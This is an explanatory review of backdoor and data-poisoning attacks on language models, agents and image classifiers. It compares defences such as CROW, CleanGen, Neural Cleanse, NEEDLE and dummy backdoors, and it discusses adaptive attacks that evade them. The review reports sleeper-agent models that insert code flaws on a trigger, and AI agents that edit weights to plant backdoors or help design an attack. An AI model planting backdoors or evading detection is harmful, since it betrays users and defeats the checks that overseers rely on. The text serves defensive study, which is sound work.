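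VPI was the most effective attack on average, but the attacker's control of training may have contributed little to this. Its biased answers came from GPT-4, a more capable model, while the other attacks used text from Llama-2. VPI and SFT are otherwise similar, since both fine-tune the model on biased answers about the topic. VPI with 5% poisoned data scored 0.40, about as much as SFT with 100%. If the better text explains the difference, it had about the same effect as a twentyfold increase in the poison rate. Das and colleagues suggest this explanation, but they did not test it by running VPI with Llama-2's text. A contractor who supplies 5% of the data could also buy text from a better model, without needing control of training.

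Controlling the training data also let the attacker change the form of the poisoned answers. One such change raised VPI's average score from 0.38 to 0.49 and lowered CBA's from 0.21 to 0.17.

Attempts to create a positive bias had almost no effect. The best score was 0.10, against 0.13 for the clean model, and some attacks made the answers more negative. Das and colleagues point out that the model was already favourable to all three topics, and that it predicted the favourable training texts less well than the hostile ones. The measure also partly explains the result, because the scoring instructions defined 0 as "no negativity". A neutral answer and a gushing one could therefore both score 0, and an attack that turned mild approval into flattery would barely have changed the score.

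### What two defences did to these backdoors

Das and colleagues then tested two defences that a user could try if they suspected the model but didn't know the trigger. CROW fine-tunes the suspect model so that its internal activity changes more smoothly from one layer to the next, because triggers tend to cause abrupt changes. CleanGen runs a second, clean model alongside the suspect one. When the suspect model gives a word a much higher probability than the clean model does, CleanGen uses the clean model's choice instead.

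The results below are for the negative attacks at a poison rate of 100%. The clean model's negativity was 0.13 and its exam score was 0.46.

| Attack | Negativity, no defence | After CROW | After CleanGen | Exam score, no defence | After CROW | After CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| EmbedX | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| VPI | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
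| SFT | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| DPO | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.46 |

CROW worked well against CBA and SFT, but VPI's output was more negative after the defence than before. Raising VPI's poison rate from 5% to 100% barely changed its score before the defence (0.40 to 0.39), but after CROW the 5% version scored 0.33 and the 100% version 0.46. The extra poison had made the backdoor harder to remove, which a test without a defence would have missed.

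CROW also reduced the exam scores of most models, with SFT's falling from 0.42 to 0.31. Das and colleagues see this loss as a penalty that the attacker imposes on anyone who removes the backdoor. They may be right, but their comparison figure of 0.46 appears to be for a clean model that had not gone through CROW. If CROW would also have lowered a clean model's score, part of the loss comes from the defence and would affect any model.

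Under every attack, CleanGen brought negativity close to the clean model's level and kept the exam scores at about 0.46. Its stated drawback is that the user has to keep two models in memory, which doubles the computing overhead. It had a large advantage in this test because the clean model was the one the attacker had started from. The DPO model's exam score rose from 0.31 to 0.46 under CleanGen, so the clean model must have been supplying many of the answers. A user with an equally capable clean model could use that model instead. CleanGen makes more sense when the suspect model has skills that the clean one lacks, but replacing its words might then hurt performance more than it did here.

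### Editing the finished weights

An attacker who has the trained model's weights does not need to poison any data. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022) edited the weights of trained image classifiers directly and reported success rates above 96% on four datasets. At the time, the method required expert knowledge of how the particular network worked.

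In November 2026, *Lazare, veni foras*, by Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, reported the same kind of attack on language-model agents. The attack changed fewer than ten neurons in each model. An agent with 8 billion weights then produced the attacker's command in 98.8% of test sessions that contained the trigger and in none of the ordinary test sessions. According to the paper, an AI coding agent found the central idea without human help.

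Even attackers with complete control of the weights benefited from more data. The attack on a second model, with 27 billion weights, succeeded 51.0% of the time with 23 example sessions and 83.7% with about 2,400. Zeng and colleagues call the larger models "equally vulnerable", which is hard to reconcile with those figures. For the smaller model, the extra sessions raised the success rate by less than one percentage point because it was already close to 100%.

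An expert is no longer needed either. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, edit the weights of open models that process both images and text. The agents did no training. Attack success rates were 93 to 100% for models that screen images for harmful content and 78 to 100% for models that read text in images, with little change in ordinary performance. Some edits changed as little as 0.0003% of the weights, and each attack cost less than $30 in agent fees. A safety filter stopped one of the runs.

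Dabholkar and colleagues measured success only on images that the edited model did not already classify as the attacker wanted without the trigger, so its ordinary mistakes did not inflate the success rate. Their agents also received scores for their attempts along the way. Every trial in the experiments of Muhamed and colleagues required training a model again, whereas an attacker who edits the weights only has to run the model to test the edit. Dabholkar and colleagues' agents used a few thousand such runs in total. An attacker who controls the weights can therefore get feedback with less computation, and can also confirm that the backdoor works before releasing the model, which someone who poisons a developer's data cannot do.

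None of these figures measures how much control of the weights adds to attack success. The 98.8% for the edited agent can't be compared directly with the 50.9% per try that Hu and colleagues got by poisoning pretraining data, because the models, commands and test prompts were all different. A fair test would plant the same behaviour in the same model by both routes, then put both resulting models through the same later training. The figures above are for edited models before any fine-tuning by a user.

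This attacker also needs permission to change the weights, or a way to do so without it, which poisoning does not require. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system as possible ways in, and reports that Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack. Editing may also leave clearer traces than poisoning. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) notes that capable AI agents can identify the unusual edits, and an agent in Dabholkar and colleagues' tests flagged every backdoored model and no clean ones. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), another Microsoft warning from the same month, covers both poisoned datasets and poisoned models as ways to take over coding agents. Attackers can poison datasets without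 ever having access to the weights.

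## How do the main defences work, and how well do they hold up in tests?

A defender's options always depend on what they can access. CROW works on a suspect model's weights, and CleanGen needs a clean model to run beside the suspect one. A developer who trains on bought data can inspect the data and change the training. Someone who downloads a finished model has only the weights, and a customer of an online service may see only its answers. Five well-known defences together cover these situations. Researchers designed all five for image classifiers, and most need a small set of images that the defender knows are clean.

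### Filtering the training data

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), Tran, Li and Madry proposed a method for filtering poisoned examples out of a training set. The defender needs the whole set and must be able to train the network twice. If an attacker marks a stop sign and relabels it as a speed-limit sign, the network uses different features to classify it than it uses for a genuine speed-limit sign, so the two images should produce different activations inside the network.

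The defender first trains a network on all the data, poison included. For each label, they run every image with that label through the network and record its representation, the list of numbers that the network computes just before its decision. They then find the direction v in which these lists vary most, and give each image a score:

score(x) = ((r(x) − m) · v)²

Here r(x) is the image's representation and m is the average representation for that label. If the trigger causes the largest difference between images with the same label, the poisoned images score highest. The defender deletes the highest-scoring images and trains a new network on the rest.

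The defender has to guess how many images to delete. The original method removes 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images that the defender thinks likely. If that number is 500, the filter removes 750 images, and at least 250 of them will be clean unless more than 500 images were poisoned.

### Isolating examples during training

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) instead uses differences in learning speed. A network usually learns a backdoor faster than its ordinary task, because a fixed sticker is a simpler cue than the shape and lettering of a sign.

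Early in training, the defender sets a floor for the network's error on each example. Whenever the error on an example falls below the floor, the algorithm pushes it back up. Ordinary examples end up hovering near the floor, while the error on poisoned ones tends to drop well below it regardless. The defender sets aside the examples with the lowest error, typically about 1% of the data. The rest of training minimises

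average error on the remaining examples − average error on the isolated examples.

The minus sign makes the network *unlearn* the isolated examples, which breaks the link between the trigger and the attacker's label. The defender doesn't have to catch every poisoned example, since a sample that contains the trigger may be enough. However, the method isolates 1% of the examples even when the dataset is clean, and trains the network to get them wrong. As Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) point out in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, it also requires access to the suspect data and the ability to monitor and change training. It therefore can't help someone who downloads a finished model.

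### Reconstructing the trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) works on a trained network and requires its weights and some clean images, but not the training data. Making a network without a backdoor classify every picture as a speed-limit sign usually requires a large change to each picture, whereas a change the size of a sticker is enough in a backdoored network.

For each label t, the defender searches for a patch that turns any clean image x into that label. The patch consists of a pattern p and a mask m, which determines how much of each pixel the pattern replaces. The search minimises

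error(network((1 − m)·x + m·p), t) + λ × size of m,

where λ controls how strongly the search favours small patches. This produces one patch per label, and the defender looks for a label whose patch is unusually small:

anomaly index = |patch size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD).

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a patch's size from the median. Suppose the median patch covers 100 pixels, the MAD is 10, and the patch for "speed limit" covers 20. The index is 80/14.8, or 5.4, well above the usual threshold of 2. The defender can paste the recovered patch onto clean images, keep the correct labels, and fine-tune the network on these images until the patch no longer changes its predictions.

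The search assumes that one small patch works on every image, which is true of a sticker but not of a trigger that changes with the input. It also has to run once per label, so a classifier with 1,000 labels needs 100 times as many searches as one with 10.

### Pruning and fine-tuning

In *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues found neurons that became active only when the trigger was present. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg based a defence on this finding in *Fine-Pruning* (2018), which again needs only the weights and some clean images. The defender runs the clean images through the network, measures the average activation of each neuron in a late layer, and removes neurons one by one, starting with the least active. These neurons contribute little to accuracy on clean images but may be part of the backdoor. When that accuracy starts to fall, the defender stops removing neurons and fine-tunes the remaining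 network on clean images.

Pruning and fine-tuning compensate for each other's weaknesses. Fine-tuning on clean images may barely change the backdoor by itself, because neurons that are inactive on those images receive almost no updates. Pruning alone misses neurons that serve both the backdoor and the ordinary task, but fine-tuning can at least adjust them.

### Checking inputs at run time

STRIP (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) leaves the backdoor in place and tries to stop inputs that contain the trigger from reaching the model. The defender needs clean images and the model's probability for each label, but not its weights or training data.

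When an image arrives, the defender makes N copies, blends a different clean image into each, and gives them all to the model. A stop sign blended with a photograph of a dog is confusing, so the model's probabilities are normally spread over several labels. If the image contains a strong trigger, the model usually stays confident in the attacker's label whatever the defender blends in. Average entropy measures the difference:

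H = −(1/N) × sum of p log₂ p over all labels and all N copies.

A prediction spread evenly over four labels has an entropy of 2 bits, and one that puts all its probability on a single label has an entropy of 0. The defender rejects images whose H falls below a threshold, which is set to reject a small share of clean images, say 1%. Every request needs N extra runs of the model.

### About 3,000 runs

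Abad and colleagues tested how well 16 defences like these work outside the papers that introduced them. Their paper sometimes gives the number as 15, but its list names 16, with I-BAU and BAN sharing a row. Thirteen filter data, change training, repair the model or screen inputs. They tested the other three (Neural Cleanse, Unicorn and BAN) separately as detectors. The list omits Fine-Pruning and STRIP but includes later methods from the same families.

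The three datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs with 100 labels) and ImageNet-1K (over a million photographs with 1,000 labels). Each was tested with the same four architectures, three convolutional networks and one transformer. Poison rates were 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%. The five attacks used a visible patch, a faint image laid over the whole picture, a slight warping, an adversarial pattern, and a clean-label trigger called Narcissus. The 2,798 runs that finished, not counting those for Neural Cleanse and Unicorn, took more than 170 days of computing time.

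On MNIST, PDB and NAD held attack success to about 10 to 18% and kept clean accuracy at about 92 to 99% in almost every setting. PDB plants the defender's own backdoor during training, which is meant to override the attacker's, and NAD is a refinement of fine-tuning. Both were also among the best defences on CIFAR-100, where they reduced the success of the simpler triggers to 1% or less, with clean accuracy of 60 to 70%.

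The next table gives averages at a poison rate of 1%. Networks with no poison and no defence averaged 79.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69.4% on ImageNet-1K. Across all poison rates, attacks on undefended networks succeeded about 74% of the time on CIFAR-100. The three attacks that worked on ImageNet-1K had about the same success rate there.

| Defence | What it does | CIFAR-100: ASR | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K: ASR | ImageNet-1K: clean accuracy |
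|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | deletes outliers from the training data | 63.5% | 57.9% | 84.6% | 16.0% |
| Scale-Up | screens inputs at run time | 62.4% | 63.2% | 84.7% | 19.6% |
| PDB | plants an overriding backdoor | 36.7% | 64.8% | did not finish | did not finish |
| NAD | fine-tunes with a second network as a guide | 33.2% | 64.5% | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| I-BAU | unlearns patterns that act like triggers | 24.6% | 40.2% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
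| Trap and Replace | confines the backdoor to part of the network, then replaces that part | 18.1% | 55.2% | 2.9% | 14.6% |
| Metasift | picks out a clean subset of the training data | 22.7% | 12.3% | 0.2% | 70.8% |

On ImageNet-1K, Spectral Signatures and Scale-Up left the backdoor working and lost most of the network's accuracy. NAD, I-BAU and Trap and Replace destroyed the network's accuracy. PDB was one of three defences that had not finished after ten hours. BadExpert, another run-time check, kept accuracy high but left the attack success rate (ASR) at 57%.

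No defence did well on both ImageNet-1K and CIFAR-100. Metasift was the only one that worked on ImageNet-1K, where its ASR stayed at or below 1.4% at every poison rate and its accuracy matched that of an undefended network. But on CIFAR-100 its accuracy was only 9 to 13%, even when there was no poison to remove. One possible reason is that Metasift trains on a selected subset of the images, and CIFAR-100 has only 500 per label to select from, compared with more than 1,000 in ImageNet-1K.

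On ImageNet-1K, the adversarial pattern and Narcissus attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time even without a defence, so Metasift's good results there cover only the other three attacks. Narcissus did work on CIFAR-100, where it was the hardest attack to stop. Trap and Replace gave the best compromise against it, with an attack success rate of about 22% and an accuracy of about 53%.

The results also depended on the network's architecture. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace cut the attack success rate to about 7% on one convolutional network but only to about 51% on the transformer.

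More poison made filtering less effective. With Spectral Signatures on CIFAR-100, the attack success rate rose from 41% at a poison rate of 0.5% to 95% at 20%. Part of the increase must come from the attacks, which get stronger with more poison. The rest probably comes from the filter removing genuine images instead of poisoned ones. If the attacker gives every poisoned image the same label, a rate of 20% adds 10,000 of them to a label with 500 genuine images. The genuine images are then the outliers, which the filter is designed to delete.

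Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its default settings and acknowledge that this probably understates what several of them can do. Their results therefore show what a user could expect without tuning, which is reasonable to measure because tuning a defence properly would require knowing which attack to expect. Chance also affected the results. When they repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times, accuracy hardly varied for most defences, but the attack success rate (ASR) fluctuated widely for more than half of them.

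### Why a low ASR is not enough

On ImageNet-1K, NAD's accuracy was 0.1%, which is what random guessing would achieve with 1,000 labels, yet the ASR was 50%, both with and without poison. The most likely explanation is that NAD damaged the networks so badly that each gave the same label to every image. The ASR is then 100% if that label is the attacker's target and 0% otherwise. I-BAU's ASR of 0.9% may be no more meaningful, because its networks were right only 2% of the time. A defence can lower the ASR by making the network useless, and this damage shows up only in clean accuracy.

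The same problem affects Abad and colleagues' measure of how much a defence's ASR varies between datasets. Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB had the most consistent scores, but on ImageNet-1K, Trap and Replace had an accuracy of about 14%, I-BAU had about 2%, and PDB never finished.

A defender also needs to know how a defence affects a clean model, because most models and datasets are presumably clean. With no poison in the CIFAR-100 data, PDB reduced accuracy from about 80% to 72%, and I-BAU reduced it to 40%. If one dataset in a hundred were poisoned, a developer who always used PDB would lose about eight percentage points of accuracy on 99 clean datasets for each poisoned one where it might help. That could be worthwhile for a system that controls cars, but probably not for one that sorts holiday photographs.

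Testing a defence only on clean data would be just as misleading. Anti-Backdoor Learning did not reduce accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 or ImageNet-1K data, but when 0.5% of the data was poisoned, its accuracy on ImageNet-1K fell from 69.7% to 0.2%. It is not clear why so little poison had such a large effect.

A false alarm is a detector's equivalent of lost accuracy. Abad and colleagues poisoned ten models in each setting and checked how many the three detectors identified. The detectors found most of the successful backdoors of the simpler kinds but missed Narcissus. A test on poisoned models alone can't show how often a detector flags clean models, and a detector that identified all ten poisoned models would still be of little use if it also flagged half of all clean ones.

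### Does later training remove backdoors from language models?

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) found that standard safety training failed to remove backdoors they had planted in language models. They had trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and to insert security flaws when it gave another. The safety training included fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training against prompts that brought out bad behaviour. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training taught some models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they misbehaved when it appeared but not on similar prompts.

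Safety training that never includes the trigger, like clean pretraining text, contains no examples that conflict with the backdoor. It removes the backdoor only if the behaviour it teaches happens to generalise to prompts containing the trigger.

Further training on clean data removes some backdoors but not others. Later attempts to reproduce the earlier result with open models had mixed outcomes, depending on the model, the training algorithm and how the backdoor was trained in. In some runs, a backdoor disappeared and then returned as training continued. Souly and colleagues almost entirely removed a backdoor planted in fine-tuning by training the model on 100,000 clean examples, but the file-path backdoor of Hu and colleagues survived three stages of clean training.

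Two recent experiments also show that clean fine-tuning is unreliable. Kim and colleagues used it on six backdoors in Gemma-3-4B, a small open chat model, and the average ASR fell from 99.5% to 69%. The standard deviation was 42 percentage points, which suggests that fine-tuning removed some of the backdoors almost completely and barely affected others. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests after three different attacks had trained it to comply when a trigger was present. The ASR fell from 78% to 24% when the trigger was a sentence structure, but only from 93% to 88% when it was a writing style.

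### Removing a backdoor with a known trigger

A defender who has found the trigger can target the backdoor directly. Kim and colleagues' NEEDLE method does this by editing the weights without further training. The defender needs access to the weights and must know exactly how the trigger appears in a prompt, but doesn't need the poisoned data or a clean copy of the model.

NEEDLE first gives the model the same kinds of prompt with and without the trigger. At each layer, the difference in average internal activity between the two cases gives a direction, b, that represents the backdoor. Deleting everything along b would remove the backdoor, but b overlaps with the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. In a test on one backdoor, deleting b increased the share of harmful requests the model answered by 14 percentage points.

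NEEDLE therefore also estimates four refusal directions, by comparing refusals with compliant answers to harmful prompts. Let u be the part of b that is at right angles to all four, and W the weights through which a layer adds its output to the model's internal state. The edit is

new W = W − u(b · W) / |u|².

Because b − u is at right angles to u, b · u equals |u|², so the new weights produce no output along b. The edit doesn't change the output along the refusal directions because u is at right angles to them. NEEDLE applies this edit to the middle and later layers in turn, with a small correction at each layer for side effects of the earlier edits. For the same backdoor, harmful answers then increased by 5.8 points instead of 14.

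The six backdoors combined two kinds of trigger with three behaviours: insulting the user, refusing harmless requests, and inserting a secret key into computer code. The table gives averages over all six.

| Defence | Knows the trigger? | ASR, Gemma-3-4B | ASR, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Clean fine-tuning | no | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| Fine-tuning with the trigger added to ordinary prompts | yes | 29.4% | 29.6% |
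| NEEDLE | yes | 1.7% | 5.0% |

NEEDLE reduced the two models' ability on standard tests by 0.5% and 0.7%. CROW lowered the attack success rate on Gemma to 5%, but it also reduced the model's ability by 15% and made it answer many more harmful requests. With NEEDLE, the rate of harmful answers rose by 4.0 points on Gemma and fell by 3.7 on Qwen. The fall on Qwen comes entirely from one backdoor, where the rate dropped by 28.5 points. For the other five, it rose by an average of 1.2 points.

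The fairest comparison is with the simpler method in the third row, since its defender also knows the trigger. NEEDLE's averages are far better, but the whole difference comes from the code backdoor. On the insult and refusal backdoors, the simpler method left an ASR of at most 1% and did at least as well as NEEDLE in seven of eight cases. On the code backdoor, it left an ASR of 84 to 92%, while NEEDLE left 0%.

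A difference in data may explain this. The code backdoor responds only when the trigger appears in a request for code. Kim and colleagues used coding prompts to find NEEDLE's backdoor direction, while the simpler method, as they describe it, trained on general instructions. If few of those instructions asked for code, the training would have had little effect on the backdoor. NEEDLE did change the models' ordinary answers much less, which is an advantage for anyone who wants to preserve the rest of a model's behaviour.

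NEEDLE was weakest against the refusal backdoor, with an attack success rate of up to 15.5% on Qwen. It had to remove behaviour close to the behaviour it was designed to protect, which made a conflict unavoidable.

### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

Most defenders don't know the trigger. Iwahana and colleagues assume only that the defender knows the attacker's aim, such as making the model comply with harmful requests. The defender fine-tunes the suspect model to add a second, "dummy" backdoor with the same aim and a trigger the defender chooses. The defender then fine-tunes the model on prompts that contain the dummy trigger, paired with safe answers. Removing the dummy backdoor this way should also weaken the original if both depend on the same internal changes.

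Iwahana and colleagues checked that assumption first. For each trigger, they averaged the change in the model's internal activity when the trigger was added to a prompt. They then measured the cosine similarity between the changes for different triggers, which is 1 if two changes point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. In the middle and later layers, similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types. Some of this similarity may arise because the triggers lead to similar answers.

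The defence cut the ASR from 55–93% to 0–7% across all nine combinations of three models and three kinds of trigger. Another language model scored the quality of ordinary answers, which stayed about the same or improved slightly on Llama and Qwen but fell from roughly 4.6 out of 10 to 4.1 on Mistral. BEEAR, an earlier defence, cut the ASR of one backdoor in Llama from 84% to 8%, but the quality score fell from 5.3 to 1.6.

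Using a dummy backdoor to remove a real one relies on the strong assumption that the defender knows the attacker's aim. Iwahana and colleagues found that using a dummy that made the model insult people did not reliably remove a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. They suggest planting several dummies with different aims, though this would take more resources and might damage the model.

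In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested a similar procedure for a defender who knows neither the trigger nor the aim. Their agents had backdoors that made them delete files, send data to outsiders or transfer money. In each of 115 experiments, they trained a second backdoor with a different trigger and behaviour into an agent that already had one.

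The paper reports that this first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Another 19 were rerouted, meaning that the old trigger now set off the new behaviour, 10 partly survived and 15 remained fully intact. Those 44 backdoors are 38% of the 115, not the 44% that an erasure rate of 56% would leave, so the share erased may have been as high as 62%. Either way, stopping after the first step is unsafe, because a rerouted backdoor still responds to a trigger that the defender doesn't know about.

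The second step was to unlearn the new backdoor. When Huang and colleagues trained the agent simply to carry on with the user's task, the original backdoor's ASR was below 5% in 21 of 22 runs, and the agents' completion rate on ordinary tasks was about four percentage points lower. When they trained it to point out the trigger and decline the malicious action, the original backdoor's ASR was below 5% in 14 of 18 runs.

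Backdoors were harder to remove when a model had several. In agents with two to four backdoors, adding a new one erased only 36% of the originals. Unlearning the new one then brought the attack success rate below 5% in 19 of 21 cases.

These results are better than the mismatched test by Iwahana and colleagues suggested. The behaviours may have been more alike, since deleting a file and transferring money are both unwanted commands to a tool, whereas insulting a user has little in common with answering a dangerous question. The backdoors may also have been unusually easy to overwrite, because Huang and colleagues trained their agents to produce a set phrase whenever they recognised a trigger, so that recognition and action could be measured separately. A real attacker would have no reason to include this phrase.

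An agent can also stop acting on a trigger but still recognise it. Huang and colleagues examined the internal activity of one treated agent and found traces of the original trigger in the intermediate layers, even though the agent behaved normally. A low attack success rate after treatment is not enough to tell whether further training could turn those traces back into a working backdoor.

### Rewriting the training data

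A developer who controls the training data can try to keep a backdoor out of the model. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) use a language model to rewrite every training example before fine-tuning. For each example, the system finds the most similar texts in a trusted collection and gives them to the rewriting model with instructions to produce a safe version. The developer doesn't have to know the trigger or decide which examples are suspicious.

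Across four models and five attacks, rewriting reduced the average ASR from 74.6% to 30.7%, which is still high enough to be harmful. Without the trusted texts, the same rewriter and instructions reduced it only to 40.2%. Halloran and Bhatt also prove, under their assumptions, that trusted texts make a safe rewrite more likely, but not how much more likely.

They checked the effect on clean data by rewriting an ordinary fine-tuning dataset and training all four models on it. Average scores on seven standard tests stayed the same for one model and improved slightly for the other three. These tests mostly measure general knowledge and reasoning, so they might not show whether rewriting had removed specialised material that a developer wanted the model to learn.

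In a timed test on the largest model, rewriting increased the total time for preparation, training and testing from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes. CleanGen increased it to 33.7 minutes, nearly all of it spent generating answers. The gap grows as the model is used, because a developer rewrites each dataset only once, while CleanGen slows down every answer.

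## What changes when the attacker knows the defence?

Abad and colleagues took all five attacks they tested from earlier papers and did not redesign them for each defence. Their experiments are therefore fixed tests, which use an attack designed without the defence in mind, usually because the attack came first. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. Athalye and colleagues say that the attacker starts only once the defence is completely specified, and that only the threat model limits what the attacker may do. If the developers then change the defence, they need a new adaptive test, much as they would need fresh test data after adjusting a classifier to do well on the old data.

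An attacker who knows the defence can still use any fixed attack, so their best result is at least as good as the best fixed attack's, and it can be much better. *TED-LaST* (2025) reports that STRIP, which checks inputs at run time, works against standard attacks but is worse at telling triggered inputs from ordinary ones when the attack is adaptive.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports a more extreme case. Its method searches the weights of small language models for a trigger phrase, and it correctly identified part of the phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then tested attacks designed to evade the method. One hid the trigger in all 16 models but destroyed the backdoor in four of them. Another hid it in all eight models, with attack success still at 100% and clean accuracy unchanged.

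### Why assume that the attacker knows?

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs advised that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy gets hold of the system. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to machine learning. They consider it unreasonable to expect a defence's algorithm to stay secret, even from an attacker who can't see inside the model. Their view is hard to dispute for backdoor defences, since about 80% of the papers Abad and colleagues reviewed come with source code.

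A defender may still keep a small secret, as users of encryption keep their keys. Carlini and colleagues require that the defender can easily replace the secret if it leaks, and that nobody can work it out by querying the system. New random numbers drawn for each input would meet both requirements. If the defender instead added the same secret numbers to every output, an attacker could find them by comparing the actual outputs with the expected ones.

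*Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (2025) tests a replaceable secret. The defence chooses its settings through a partly random search, which the defender can repeat to get different ones. When an attacker prepared for one set of settings, others found by the search still weakened the backdoor. However, this attacker had not prepared for the method as a whole. Carlini and colleagues warn that a vast number of possible secrets doesn't necessarily make a defence much harder to defeat.

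Secrecy also affects who discovers a system's flaws. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) models this as a game between honest hackers, who report flaws so that the owner can fix them, and criminal hackers, who exploit them. Each hacker decides which system to examine, if any. Closed systems are harder to examine, and criminal hackers usually gain more from finding a flaw than honest ones do.

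As an invented example, suppose a flaw is worth $5,000 to an honest hacker and $50,000 to a criminal, and examining the closed system costs $10,000. No honest hacker will examine it, but a criminal will if the chance of finding the flaw first is better than one in five. If examining an open system costs nothing, both will do it. Park and Park prove that, under their conditions, criminals are more likely to be the first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one.

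The proof requires enough potential hackers that a closed system is unlikely to escape attention, and at least some honest hackers who can examine the open system for free. The first condition may fail for one company's data filter, which perhaps very few people would try to defeat. Park and Park also accept that publishing the details of a system helps attackers, but argue that the benefits of openness are greater. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) takes a similar view and objects mainly to relying on secrecy as the primary protection, rather than to using it as one measure among many.

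### Attackers who don't know, or can't use what they know

Someone who poisons web pages can read every published defence and still not know which one a developer uses. They also have to act before the developer does. A developer can filter pages written in 2024 with a method invented in 2026, which even the most carefully adapted attack from 2024 could not have been designed to evade. Someone who makes adversarial examples has an easier task, because they can study the finished model and its defence before choosing an input. Most of the advice on adaptive tests comes from research on adversarial examples, so it may be somewhat too pessimistic about data poisoning. But the defender keeps this advantage only by continuing to adopt new defences, because the attacker can try again.

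Other attackers may know the defence but be unable to act on that knowledge. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues this about systems that detect intruders in network traffic. Real attackers can't see such a system's gradients, and the paper cites earlier researchers who found no concrete evidence that anyone had used gradients to evade one. It concludes that most defences against gradient-based attacks take a lot of resources and achieve little.

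Backdoor attackers are more likely to be limited by their access to the training data than by not knowing the defence. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI and found that research on backdoors assumes attackers can alter an unrealistically large share of the training data. If an attack adapted to the defence requires altering 5% of the data, knowing the defence doesn't help an attacker who can alter only 0.01%.

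These are good reasons to report fixed tests as well as adaptive ones. Carlini and colleagues, by contrast, see no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence. Their view is right for anyone claiming that a defence is secure, but too strict for a company estimating its total losses, since most of its attackers may be poorly informed. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence of this, though, because successful attackers have little reason to publish their methods. Attackers also need less expertise now that AI agents can plant backdoors.

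### How often do researchers test it?

Abad and colleagues found that about 58% of the 183 papers in their review considered an adaptive attacker. The rate was about 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences, which is consistent with the overall figure because the review covers nearly three AI papers for every security paper. They write in their introduction that such tests are "almost never" done, but their counts contradict this and are the better guide.

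More than 70 of the papers therefore had no adaptive attacker. For the rest, the count doesn't show how hard the researchers tried to beat the defence. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025), for example, assumes in its main experiments that attackers are unaware of the defence, and puts the detailed adaptive tests in an appendix.

Some attacks are called adaptive but weren't designed against the defence being tested. *Mellivora Capensis* (2024) tests its defence against three of these, all from earlier papers. The module-switching paper includes a 2023 attack with "adaptive" in its name, alongside a test designed for its own defence. These earlier attacks may well be harder to stop than BadNets, but using them is still a fixed test.

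Part of the reason is that new attacks are expensive to create and evaluate. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that research on language models often relies on fixed collections of attacks for this reason. The paper concerns a different kind of attack, in which someone hides instructions in text that a language model will read.

### When the defence's developers run the test

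A defence's developers usually run the adaptive test themselves. If their best attack succeeds 5% of the time, 5% is a lower bound on the success rate an informed attacker can achieve, and the true rate could be far higher. The developers also have a reason to stop early, because they want the attack to fail. Carlini and colleagues point out that attacks often fail only because the person running them made a correctable mistake.

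In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around all thirteen published defences they examined, even though the developers of each had attempted adaptive tests. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and they concluded that this kind of testing cannot be automated. Since then, AI agents have become able to help design attacks, as one did for Microsoft's weight-editing attack, so thorough tests may now take less work for both developers and attackers.

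All thirteen were defences against adversarial examples. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that this field still has no defence that is scalable, provably reliable and robust in practice. Outside researchers also rarely re-test published defences. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues estimated one such paper for every ten that proposed new defences.

Khilar's tests show that a defence can seem robust if its developer stops testing too early. The method first faced attackers who tried to avoid it, and it still found the trigger in 12 of 14 models in one test and 10 of 12 in another. Two later attacks defeated it.

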